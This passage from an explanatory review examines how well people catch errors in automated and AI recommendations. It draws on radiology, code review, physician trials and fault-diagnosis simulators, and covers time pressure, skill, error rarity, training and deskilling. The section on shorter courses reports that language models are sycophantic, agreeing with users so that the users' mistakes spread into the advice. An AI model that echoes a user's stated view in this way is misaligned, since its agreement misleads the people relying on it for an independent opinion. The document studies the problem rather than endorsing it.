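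The aid still affected how people searched. When a bag contained no weapon, they stopped sooner with the aid than without it. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey) describes a later experiment with a simulated medical task, in which people also searched less when they were in a hurry and when they had an aid. Time pressure and an aid both make it easier to overlook something that the machine has missed.

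Rosbach and colleagues cite another luggage experiment as an example of lower reliance under time pressure. People had either 4.5 or nine seconds per bag, and some received advice from an automated aid. When the advice came before their own inspection, the shorter limit made people less accurate with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for those without the aid.

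People who take longer over a decision are not always more accurate. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision than people under less pressure, and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. Yet they were less accurate and worse at telling when to follow the advice. They may have spent some of the extra time worrying.

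### Reading speed without a machine

A small experiment with radiologists working without AI gives some idea of how review time alone affects the chance of finding an error. Five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 similar ones twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of the 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of the 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

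In everyday practice, radiologists choose their own pace. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied 5,191 CT scans of the bowel read by seven specialists at two hospitals. The researchers compared the specialists' speed using only scans in which the reader had reported no polyps, because measuring and describing a polyp takes extra time. The slower readers found more polyps that later examination confirmed but did not raise proportionally more false alarms, so they were not simply reporting anything suspicious.

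A 16% longer reading time was associated with about a 1% increase in detection, which is a weak relationship. Seven readers are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as slower readers being generally more conscientious.

Obaro and colleagues point to similar evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel while withdrawing a camera. Doctors who took less than six minutes to withdraw it had less than half the detection rate of those who took longer. Several countries now use withdrawal time to measure quality. Again, nobody assigned the doctors to be fast or slow, so the difference may overstate what a fast doctor would gain by slowing down.

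Reading time also only partly explains missed polyps. The specialists confirmed polyps in 12.3% of the first scans they read each day, but in only 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. At one hospital, their reading time had fallen by then from about 20 minutes per scan to 16, while at the other it stayed the same. Tiredness can therefore reduce how much a reader finds per minute, which means a higher κ in the search model. The difference could also arise if the hospitals put more urgent scans, with more to find, at the start of the day, although both normally worked in date order.

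AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read an average of 46.6 scans in shifts with a diagnostic error and 34.1 in shifts without one. Some difference would appear even if the risk per scan never changed, because a shift with more scans has more opportunities for a mistake. The averages are therefore consistent with busy radiologists making more mistakes per scan, but don't establish it.

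### Errors that hardly ever occur

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in visual searches in 2005. *When Not to Operate on Acute Cases*, a review of emergency abdominal scans, applies their finding to abnormalities in radiology.

The review calls this a "vigilance decrement", but that term usually means a decline in attention during a long task, such as the specialists' fall in detection over the day. People can miss a rare target even when they have just started.

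Lijo's formula offers one explanation. When errors are rare, even a perfectly rational reviewer spends less time checking and so catches a smaller share of them. The reviewer in the earlier example should catch 83% of errors if they occur in 5% of drafts, but only 15% if they occur in 1%. The lower rate is sensible only if her estimate of the harm from a missed error is right. If a missed error does 6,000 minutes of harm instead of 600, she should spend about 12 minutes on each draft at a 1% error rate and catch around 92% of errors.

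People may not make that adjustment, because reviewers hardly slow down to guard against a disaster they have never seen. Passport officers, for example, seldom see a fraudulent application.

Like the passport test, other experiments may overstate how well reviewers find errors at work, where errors are much rarer. Half of the bags in the luggage experiment contained a weapon, and in several of the medical experiments at least 30% of the AI's answers were wrong.

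### Why the fastest reviewers can be the most accurate

Slower reviewers do not necessarily catch more errors. In the aneurysm experiment, the very experienced radiologists were both the fastest group and the best at dismissing false alarms.

The search model shows how a reviewer who takes longer can catch fewer errors than a faster one, even though both would catch more with extra time. The hypothetical expert caught 70% of errors in four minutes, while the hypothetical novice caught 54% in 12 minutes.

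This can happen even when the expert and the novice both choose their time sensibly. With the ceiling added, the threshold becomes κ ÷ (*b*(*c* − *R*)). At a 5% error rate and the same costs as before, the expert should check for 6.7 minutes and the novice for 7.6. The expert will then catch 85% of the errors and the novice 43%. Another five minutes each would raise this to 93% for the expert and 55% for the novice.

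Comparisons between people therefore mix the effects of time and skill. The seven specialists in Obaro's study all had specific training and had each read more than 500 of these scans, so they probably differed less in skill than a group of experts and novices would. That may be why the benefit of reading slowly was visible among them.

Difficulty causes a similar problem when researchers compare cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study in which radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT scans with reporting errors and 25.0 minutes on comparison scans. The difference was not significant, but this does not show that speed is irrelevant, because radiologists spend longer on difficult scans and also make more mistakes on them. A reader may have spent 26 minutes on a scan that needed 40. The same problem arises when researchers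 compare the time programmers spent on code defects they caught and defects they missed.

Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* covers a review of this debate by Muroff and Berlin, who found that many of the studies involved only a few radiologists and a limited number of scans. Some faster radiologists may simply have a lower κ, though slower radiologists often describe themselves as more careful, which implies that the faster ones are careless. Comparing a reviewer's own performance on similar items with different amounts of time is necessary to find out whether she is going too fast.

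## What do studies of software review show?

In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change to a program before it is added to the shared code, and can accept it, reject it or ask for corrections. The change may come from a colleague or an AI model.

Code review is a good setting for studying who catches errors because researchers can plant defects, time reviewers and measure their programming skill. In studies so far, more proficient programmers have caught more defects. Reviewers have also found more in slower reviews than in fast ones, but it is harder to establish whether the extra time was the cause.

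### Lines per hour

The older research on review speed concerns code that people wrote. In 2006 Smart Bear, which sells review software, completed a study of 50 developers at Cisco. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear's own summary on AgileConnection, covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months.

Smart Bear measured defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density was lower when reviewers read more than 400 to 500 lines per hour, and when they reviewed more than about 200 lines at once. The company advised reviewing at most 400 lines and stopping after an hour. It derived the one-hour limit from its limits on size and speed, but reading 400 lines at no more than 400 lines per hour takes at least an hour, so those limits don't imply a one-hour maximum. A better reason to stop, which the company also mentions, is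 that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

Reviewers could find more defects in slower reviews even if speed had no effect on what they noticed, because writing up defects takes time. Suppose a reviewer reads two 200-line changes with equal care, taking 20 minutes over each. One is clean, so her speed is 600 lines per hour. The other contains five defects, and she needs four minutes to write up each one. That review takes 40 minutes, so her speed falls to 300 lines per hour.

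The defect counts are uncertain too. The blogger Conley, who summarised the full study, says Smart Bear did not fully trust the defect logs, so it read 300 of the reviews and counted every change that would not have happened without the review, which could include matters of taste. Conley was also puzzled that the number of defects found per hour did not seem to depend on the reviewer's experience.

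A low defect count can also have opposite explanations. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes explaining the code, and reviewers found hardly any defects in it. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have checked only that the code did what the notes described. Smart Bear read a sample of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers had argued with the notes or looked at other parts of the code.

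In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) addressed one weakness of such comparisons, that slow reviewers may simply be better programmers. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers record their own time and defects. Review speed still predicted the share of defects removed after they allowed for each developer's ability. Reviews at 200 lines per hour or less found more than half of the defects in the code. Nobody assigned the developers a speed, so something else about the slower reviews may have made them more effective.

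Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) report on another experiment in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*. Changing the team size and the number of sessions made no significant difference to defect detection, although some combinations took far longer. The results varied widely for other reasons. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) summarise this research in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* as showing that the reviewers' expertise mattered most.

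### Code that looks fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on both skill and time, in which 36 people did six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote a function, and the participant could read, run or edit it, or ask the agent about it, before handing it off.

The code also had to pass a set of automatic checks. The researchers told participants that these covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code. Each participant had two tasks of each kind:

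- The agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- The code had a silent defect: it was wrong but still passed.
- The code failed visibly, and a comment explained the problem.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Those who rated themselves as better at Python did better:

| | Beginners | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 23 | 7 |
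| Silent defects resolved | 16.7% | 39.1% | 57.1% |

The trend was statistically significant, but the beginner and advanced groups were very small. Each person had two silent defects to resolve, so the percentages correspond to 2 of 12 for beginners and 8 of 14 for advanced programmers. If one beginner had resolved both defects instead of neither, and one advanced programmer had resolved neither instead of both, the rates would have been 33% and 43%. The direction of the result agrees with the radiology experiments, but its size is very uncertain.

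The researchers also relied on participants' own ratings of their Python skill and did not have them write the same functions without the agent. Advanced programmers may have resolved more defects because they doubted the agent more or because they understood the code better.

People who often delegated long tasks to an AI agent were not measurably more thorough or successful than those who rarely did. A sample of 36 people is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that regular users learn to spot an agent's mistakes.

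### Where the checking went wrong

Participants did more than run the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but often the extra step could not have revealed the defect.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up each customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a customer with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the code would return $50 when the customer should owe nothing. To choose that test, a participant had to realize that the code might handle refunds incorrectly.

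Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in the 43 tasks where the defect survived:

- In 6, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem that the code did not have.
- In 5, a test exposed the defect but the participant did not realise it.
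- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. More time would have helped only if they had used it to try something different. The search model's assumption that each minute brings a new chance of finding the defect does not hold for someone who reruns the same example for ten minutes.

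Participants seldom realised they had missed the defect, and gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they did. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they resolved the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, unlike the novice radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. An organisation therefore could not have found the missed defects by asking these participants which tasks they were unsure about.

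Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task they got right, on a five-point scale. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding and fixing the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

### Ten minutes or six

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference does not show that the longer review led them to the defect.

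The time covers the whole task, including any repair. Someone who finds a defect has to work out a correction, ask the agent to make it or edit the code herself, and test the result, while someone who misses it can hand the code off straight away. If repairs took about five minutes, the two groups would have spent the same time searching. The association between time and success remained after the researchers adjusted for the round, the order of tasks and repeated results from the same person, but these adjustments don't remove repair time. To exclude it, the researchers would have to compare how long people searched before first noticing a problem.

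Participants also spent more of their time not typing in tasks where they resolved the defect (62%) than in tasks where they missed it (43%). They may have been reading and thinking, as the researchers suggest, or waiting for the agent to finish a repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones.

The averages for individual tasks show how much depended on the defect:

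| What the agent's code did wrong | Resolved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one time slot | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |
| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes |
| Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes |
| Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes |
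| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes |

Participants spent the least time on the billing task and resolved the most defects there. They spent over two minutes longer on the task with back-to-back classes, but only one person in 12 succeeded, so time alone would be a poor guide to whether anyone had caught that defect. It was a single wrong symbol, "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

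### After a visible failure

When participants met a silent defect directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, they resolved 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success can undo the effect. Scrutiny also falls after a long run of good results, but this decline would be unusually fast.

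The evidence for this is weak. Overall, participants resolved about 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure. The 50% is only modestly above that rate, so the contrast depends mostly on the 9.1%, which comes from six people. Each round had three tasks, and those six always met the silent defect last, when they may have been tired or keen to finish.

Participants improved more clearly between rounds, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They did extra checks on the code about as often as before, but more of the checks addressed the particular task, and participants understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every participant received the task results and there was no comparison group without them. After failing a task,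 one participant decided that there might be a trap in the questions. The agent was in fact wrong in two tasks out of three in this experiment, but a programmer at work would have less reason to suspect a trap.

### When AI reviews the code

An agent can also act as the reviewer. It leaves comments on a change, such as "this value may be missing", and the developer decides whether to act on them. Each comment is a recommendation that may be wrong, and the agent may have overlooked more serious problems.

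*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed programs with planted issues. Some reviews started from ChatGPT's comments, and the developers kept 89% of the issues it had raised. They also looked mainly at the places it had pointed out, whereas developers without its help commented on a much wider range. The AI's comments did not help them find more of the serious issues. Developers saved no time either, even when the researchers gave them a supposedly automatic review that correctly listed every planted issue.

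In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten people at the Swedish company WirelessCar try two versions of an AI assistant, one that gave its review at the start and one that only answered questions. Most preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code, but some wanted to lead the review themselves when they knew the code well. One participant worried that they might focus on the AI's suggestions and miss something else. If people followed these preferences, they would rely on the AI most for large changes and unfamiliar code, where they are least able to tell what it has missed.

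### Who accepts an agent's comments?

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 review comments that three AI agents left on public software projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

The researchers measured experience by ranking the developers within each project by how many changes they had written and reviewed. They called the top 20% core developers and the rest peripheral. This ranking reflects practice on a particular project, which is closer to task experience than years of service would be. When the author of a change resolved a Copilot comment, that author was a core developer in 78.1% of cases, compared with 54.6% for Cursor and 58.4% for Codex.

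Core developers write more of the code and probably receive more comments, so these figures do not show that they are more willing to accept an agent's comments. Suppose core developers receive 800 of 1,000 comments and resolve 70% of them (560), while peripheral developers receive the other 200 and resolve 80% (160). Core developers then account for 78% of the resolved comments, even though they are less likely to accept any given one.

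The replies to unresolved comments give a better idea of how experience matters. Cynthia and colleagues read 284 discussions with core developers and 186 with peripheral ones. Converting their counts into shares of each group gives:

| Developer's response | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| The code is that way on purpose | 29% | 17% |
| The agent's comment is incorrect | 11% | 19% |
| Accepted the comment without marking it resolved | 19% | 32% |

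Core developers more often defended the code as a deliberate choice, which usually requires knowing why the project works as it does. Peripheral developers more often accepted the agent's comments, but they were also more likely to call them incorrect, so these less experienced developers were not simply deferring to the agent.

Most unresolved comments never received a reply, so these discussions may be unusual. The study also gives no catch rate, because nobody established which comments were right. A core developer who rejected a false alarm and one who defended a real mistake would both appear in the top row.

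Convenience also seems to affect acceptance. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those without one. Comments with a code change may be better, or developers may accept them because applying the change takes less effort.

### Extra time at Meta

Randomised trials at Meta provide unusually good evidence that AI suggestions can change how long a review takes. Meta had built a tool that read a human reviewer's comment and proposed a code change to address it. In the first trial, in October and November 2024, only some reviews included the AI's proposed changes.

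Meta's AI-generated patches were meant to save work for the code's author, but they slowed reviewers down. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them. Meta found that reviewers felt they had to check the AI's patches as well as the author's code. In a second trial, it collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to. The increases shrank to 0.42% and 1.24%, neither of which was statistically significant.

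Reviewers can spend longer on a review without looking more closely at the original code. Meta's reviewers had more to check, and they may have given the author's code the same attention as before or even less. Maddila and colleagues did not measure how many defects reviewers caught, so the extra minutes might have served no purpose or might have stopped some bad patches. Code authors applied the AI's patches at almost the same rate in both trials, for 10.7% and 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change. If reviewers had been catching many bad patches, collapsing the patches could have let more through, but the company's figures cannot show whether it did.

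Research on labelling AI-written code has the same gap. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked the eye movements of people reviewing code with and without labels showing which parts a language model had written. The researchers planted faults in the code but chose not to measure whether the reviewers found them.

### Larger changes and shallower reviews

Many developers believe that they now review less thoroughly. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590, most of whom used AI for reviewing. They asked those who had worked before AI-assisted programming what had changed:

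| Since AI-assisted programming | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| I did a less thorough review than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

Reviewers read more lines per hour when changes are larger or when they are under pressure to hurry. If a typical change grows from 200 to 400 lines and the reviewer still has half an hour, her speed doubles from 400 to 800 lines per hour. That is well above Smart Bear's recommended limit, though that limit was based on code written by people.

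In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of the developers who answered questions about using AI for review worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on it. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. Both views could be right if AI finds problems that developers would have missed while they read less of the code themselves. But the survey recorded opinions, and the confident participants in *Looks Fine to Me* show how poorly people can judge whether they have missed something. Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey responded, and those with strong feelings about code review may have been more likely to do so.

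Some of the interviewed developers used to spend less time checking code from colleagues whose work was usually good. They can no longer rely on this, because they often cannot tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read. One said that every change needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code".

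## Does training make reviewers harder to mislead?

Practice with a machine that fails can make people better at catching its errors, at least in a simulator. The evidence that general teaching about AI helps is weaker. In one trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did much worse when an AI gave them wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with.

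### What training could change

A hospital could give the radiologist who reviews head scans several kinds of training. It could teach her about AI in general, including that such systems make mistakes and need checking. It could have her practise on the haemorrhage detector's actual errors, so that she learns that it confuses calcium with blood. Or it could have her read more scans without the detector, so that she gets better at telling the two apart herself.

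The search model illustrates how each kind of training might affect the hypothetical novice's catch rate, starting from 12 minutes of checking. The effects below are invented, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Training | Assumed effect | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54% |
| General teaching about AI | She checks for 24 minutes instead of 12 | 67% |
| Practice with the machine's errors | She finds errors of that kind in four minutes on average instead of eight | 67% for that kind |
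| Practice at the task | She can recognise 95% of errors instead of 70% | 74% |

Longer checking adds 12 minutes per item and cannot raise the hospital reviewer's catch rate above 70%. Practice with known errors adds no time to her reviews, but it may not help her catch other kinds of error. Practice at the task raises that 70% limit, though it probably takes the longest.

Training could also make reviewers reject more correct recommendations, especially if it mainly teaches them to be suspicious. A fair test of training therefore has to include cases where the automated recommendation is correct.

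### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues that later appeared in NEJM AI, tested 44 physicians who already had general training in AI. All were registered in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

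Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

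According to the trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians would name three possible diagnoses, list the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps. The main score covers all of these tasks, so it measures the quality of the physicians' reasoning, not how often they catch wrong recommendations.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
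|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors had no effect on scores for those three, a 14-point average loss means a loss of about 28 points per case with an error. If the errors also had no effect on the 30% of physicians who never consulted ChatGPT, the other physicians lost about 40 points per case with an error.

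The trial can't show whether the course worked, because everyone in it had taken the course and nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. The course prevented almost half of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, but none if they would have lost 14, as the trained physicians did. The trial does show that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training.

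Researchers could measure the benefit of the course by randomly assigning physicians to take it before or after the test. Everyone would get the same mix of right and wrong advice, and the researchers would compare how often each group rejected wrong advice and how often it rejected right advice.

An earlier trial in Pakistan also had no untrained comparison group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Both groups had received AI training, so the difference of almost 30 points reflects access to the model, although the researchers cite it as evidence of a critical need for AI education. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that their training had not taught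 them to make full use of its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of prompts shown during review, also included only AI-trained physicians.

### Would any wrong information do the same harm?

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the effect resembles the known harm of any inaccurate information. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also become less accurate. In the trial, the wrong information always came from ChatGPT, so the 14-point effect combines the ordinary harm of wrong information with any extra harm from its source.

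Researchers could separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of believing it came from an AI by showing physicians the same recommendations under different labels. They would tell one group that the advice came from an AI and another that it came from a colleague, and show both groups some right and some wrong advice. If wrong advice lowered scores by 28 points under the AI label and by 22 under the colleague label, 22 points would come from the wrong information itself and only six from the belief that an AI had produced it.

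The source of a recommendation can affect how reviewers respond, as the AI label did for the education experts studied by Goulas and colleagues, and the wording may matter too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that generative models increase automation bias because their fluent, assured language sounds more confident than the content warrants, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly. An experiment that changed only the label would miss any such effect, because both groups would read the same text.

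What to teach physicians depends on why they accept wrong diagnoses from a language model. If they are just as likely to accept a colleague's mistakes, they may need more practice in questioning all second opinions, and a course on how language models work may do little for them.

### What shorter courses change

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested general teaching and did include an untrained group, though the participants were middle-school pupils. A two-hour workshop changed how pupils used a language model on a science task, at least in the short term. The untrained pupils had the same difficulties as many pupils in earlier research, who struggled to choose effective prompts and challenge unsatisfactory answers. The researchers did not expect two hours to produce lasting expertise, and they recommend judging such courses by what people do as well as what they report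 about themselves.

Better prompts can improve the advice a reviewer gets, even if she is no better at spotting errors in it. Language models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that users' mistakes spread into the model's responses, and that both its advice and the users' final results got worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice and made the model less likely to repeat their wrong rankings, but it did not stop errors from spreading.

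This is a particular problem for a reviewer who asks a chatbot for a second opinion. If a radiologist says she thinks a bright patch is calcium, the chatbot may agree partly because she said so. Its agreement is then weaker evidence than an independent reading would be.

Even after a lesson on AI's limits, people may not know whether the AI has helped or harmed them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture and then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining 94 students did, so the students apparently noticed its influence but could not reliably tell whether it had helped them. Because every student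 received the lecture, its effect is unknown.

### Practice with a machine that fails

Researchers in Berlin have tested a more specific kind of training with a simulator of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks and diagnoses the fault, such as a blocked valve. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which each stay visible for ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers know what each person looked at before accepting the diagnosis.

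In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used the simulator with 24 participants. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might fail. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed another wrong diagnosis the aid gave at the end. That is only five people, too few to show whether the training also prevented wrong decisions.

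The benefit was also narrow. In the same line of research, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses learned to question the aid's diagnoses, but while it was reporting no fault, they did not watch the gauges any more closely for faults it had missed.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 23 participants that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. In the later test, the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

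| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at first. By the second missed alarm, the group that had received only a warning had almost caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. But neither group had experienced a wrong diagnosis before, and when one came, 74% of all participants followed it, with almost equal numbers in each group.

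Trainees therefore need to practise on each kind of failure they are supposed to catch. A radiologist who has practised only on a detector's false alarms might be good at dismissing them and still overlook a bleed that the detector has not flagged. It can be sensible to doubt a detector's alarms but trust it when it flags nothing, since a machine may be good at one function and bad at another.

### One early failure

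A larger experiment gives better evidence that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students for about four hours to diagnose faults without the aid. The students had to pass a test before continuing. The researchers then introduced the aid, explained that it was very reliable but not perfect, and told the students to check every diagnosis.

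The aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong for half of the students. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not experienced it (20.4%). Both groups had shown that they could diagnose faults unaided and had heard the same warning, so neither skill nor the warning explains the difference.

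The early failure also had a lasting effect on how the students checked. In the longer sessions, those who had experienced it looked at 97.4% of the information needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take measurably longer. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. The number of correct diagnoses before the final wrong one also made no significant difference to how many students followed it. After five correct diagnoses, 13.6% did, compared with 11.4% after 20.

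However, the whole session lasted at most about two hours, and the effect might fade over months of ordinary work. Only 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Reichenbach and colleagues also do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, which would show whether the early failure made them too suspicious.

The simulator also provides feedback that many real jobs lack. If a student accepts a wrong diagnosis, the repair fails and the alarm stays red. To give a radiologist similar practice, a hospital would have to plant errors in training cases and reveal them afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations for clinicians that include deliberately wrong AI advice, but does not test them. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after such feedback,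 which is encouraging but weak evidence.

### Checking without noticing

Some students in Reichenbach's experiment followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had looked at everything they needed to reject it. Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and six of them had skipped some of the relevant information. The other five had opened all of it, but four of them could not correctly recall what it showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, although it was much too low. The fifth student remembered the contradictory evidence but followed the aid anyway, without a clear reason.

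By contrast, only four of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling what they had checked. The researchers call the problem "looking-but-not-seeing". But they asked about it only after the students had decided, so some students may instead have noticed the low reading and later misremembered it because the aid's diagnosis implied a normal one.

Training people to complete every step of a checklist would not have helped these students. Trainees could instead practise stating what each reading means before deciding whether it fits the machine's answer. Similarly, a hospital's log would show which images a radiologist opened, but not how the radiologist interpreted them.

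### Losing the skill to review

People can also lose skills they gained from training and experience if a machine does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate most of a job and leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. That person no longer practises the task, so their skills decline, even though the situations they still have to handle are rare and difficult. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

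The first people to supervise a machine usually learned the job without it and may rely on that experience for years, but their successors may never gain it. Human review is most at risk when reviewers see the machine's answer first and only glance at the evidence. A radiologist who reads every scan herself before looking at the AI's marks is still practising that skill.

In the first experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, 56 students used aids with different degrees of automation. Those with the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they approved it, had trouble returning to manual control when the aid failed. But in an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people with the most automated aid coped better after a breakdown, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make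 that result hard to interpret. Both experiments were much too short to reveal a loss of skill over years.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues raised the same concern about experienced doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

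A fall of six percentage points could mean that the doctors had come to depend on the AI and searched less well without it. But the study was observational, so other changes could also explain the fall. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later examinations, a lower rate than they had earlier without it. Loss of skill could explain this if it also affected their work with AI, but so could a heavier workload or a change in patients.

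Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but paid less attention, which would be easier to reverse. To tell the difference, researchers could test the same doctors on recorded examinations before and after months of using AI, and compare them with doctors who worked without it over the same period.

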